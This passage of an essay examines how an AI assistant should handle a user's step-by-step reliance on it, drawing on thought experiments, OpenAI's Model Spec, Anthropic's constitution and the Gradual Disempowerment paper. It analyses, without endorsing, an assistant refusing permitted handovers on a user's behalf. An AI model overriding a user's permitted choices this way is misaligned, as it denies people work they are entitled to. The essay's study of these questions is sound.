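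A way back protects people only if they still want to use it. A Gandhi who had lost all his pacifism would refuse an antidote. If the pills wore off every month instead, the original Gandhi would decide about each new dose. The same arrangement would be terrible for Edmund, who would return to defending the slave trade every month. Offering a way back isn't paternalistic as long as the person decides when to use it, but a company can use the promise of an easy return to sell the next step.

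Some of these rules work well together. Widely spaced comparisons could help Nadia choose a limit, and a way back would reduce the harm if she chose badly. But no combination of them lets an AI distinguish Gandhi from Edmund by their approval alone, because each rejects the destination at the start and is content with it at the end. Edmund can give reasons for his new values that other people can examine, whereas Gandhi's changed only because of a pill. To treat them differently, an AI needs a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

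### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover the situation. It now lists five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

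The passage most relevant to Nadia is quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026). In it, OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. If someone might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model may say so, but it should not act as if they had already changed their mind, even if it expects them to.

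This counts against silently following each step, because the assistant can foresee Nadia's objection to state 10. It also counts against refusing the first handover on the grounds that she would regret the last. The passage best supports showing her the path and asking again. But an email is a single decision that a few minutes' thought may settle. Nadia has already reflected and still approves of each handover but not the result, so she might give the same eleven answers after more reflection.

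Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI now lets users override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects. If the assistant treated a fading friendship as a side effect, Nadia could tell it to stop mentioning it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the principles, so the principles aren't a reliable guide to how the models behave.

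In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that it does not want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. By this standard, the assistant could pay Nadia's bills without much thought but should take more care with her friends.

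Endorsement on reflection is a good test when a person's reflective judgments agree with each other. Nadia endorses relying on the assistant for each of ten activities when she considers them one at a time, but not for all ten together. An AI that applied the test to each request would approve all ten, while one that applied it to the total would have to say which request went too far.

### When a whole society accepts each step

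Nadia's handovers mostly affect her own life, but a society can also hand over its activities one at a time. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less need to serve people, and people lose the means to correct them. Each replacement may make sense to whoever adopts it, and a company that refuses may lose business to one that accepts. Individual consent doesn't settle whether this should continue, because each person consents only to their own handover but is also affected by everyone else's. Suppose each of 1,000 people gains 10 points by handing over their work, and each handover takes 0.02 points from everyone by reducing their influence. Anyone who accepts is 9.98 points better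 off than if they had refused, whatever the others do, but if everyone accepts, everyone ends up 10 points worse off than at the start. This happens even though nobody has cyclic preferences or makes a bad forecast. If an AI refused on behalf of one person and the other 999 accepted, that person would end up almost 20 points worse off than at the start. The 1,000 people would need to agree on a limit together, and an assistant that serves one person at a time cannot make that agreement for them.
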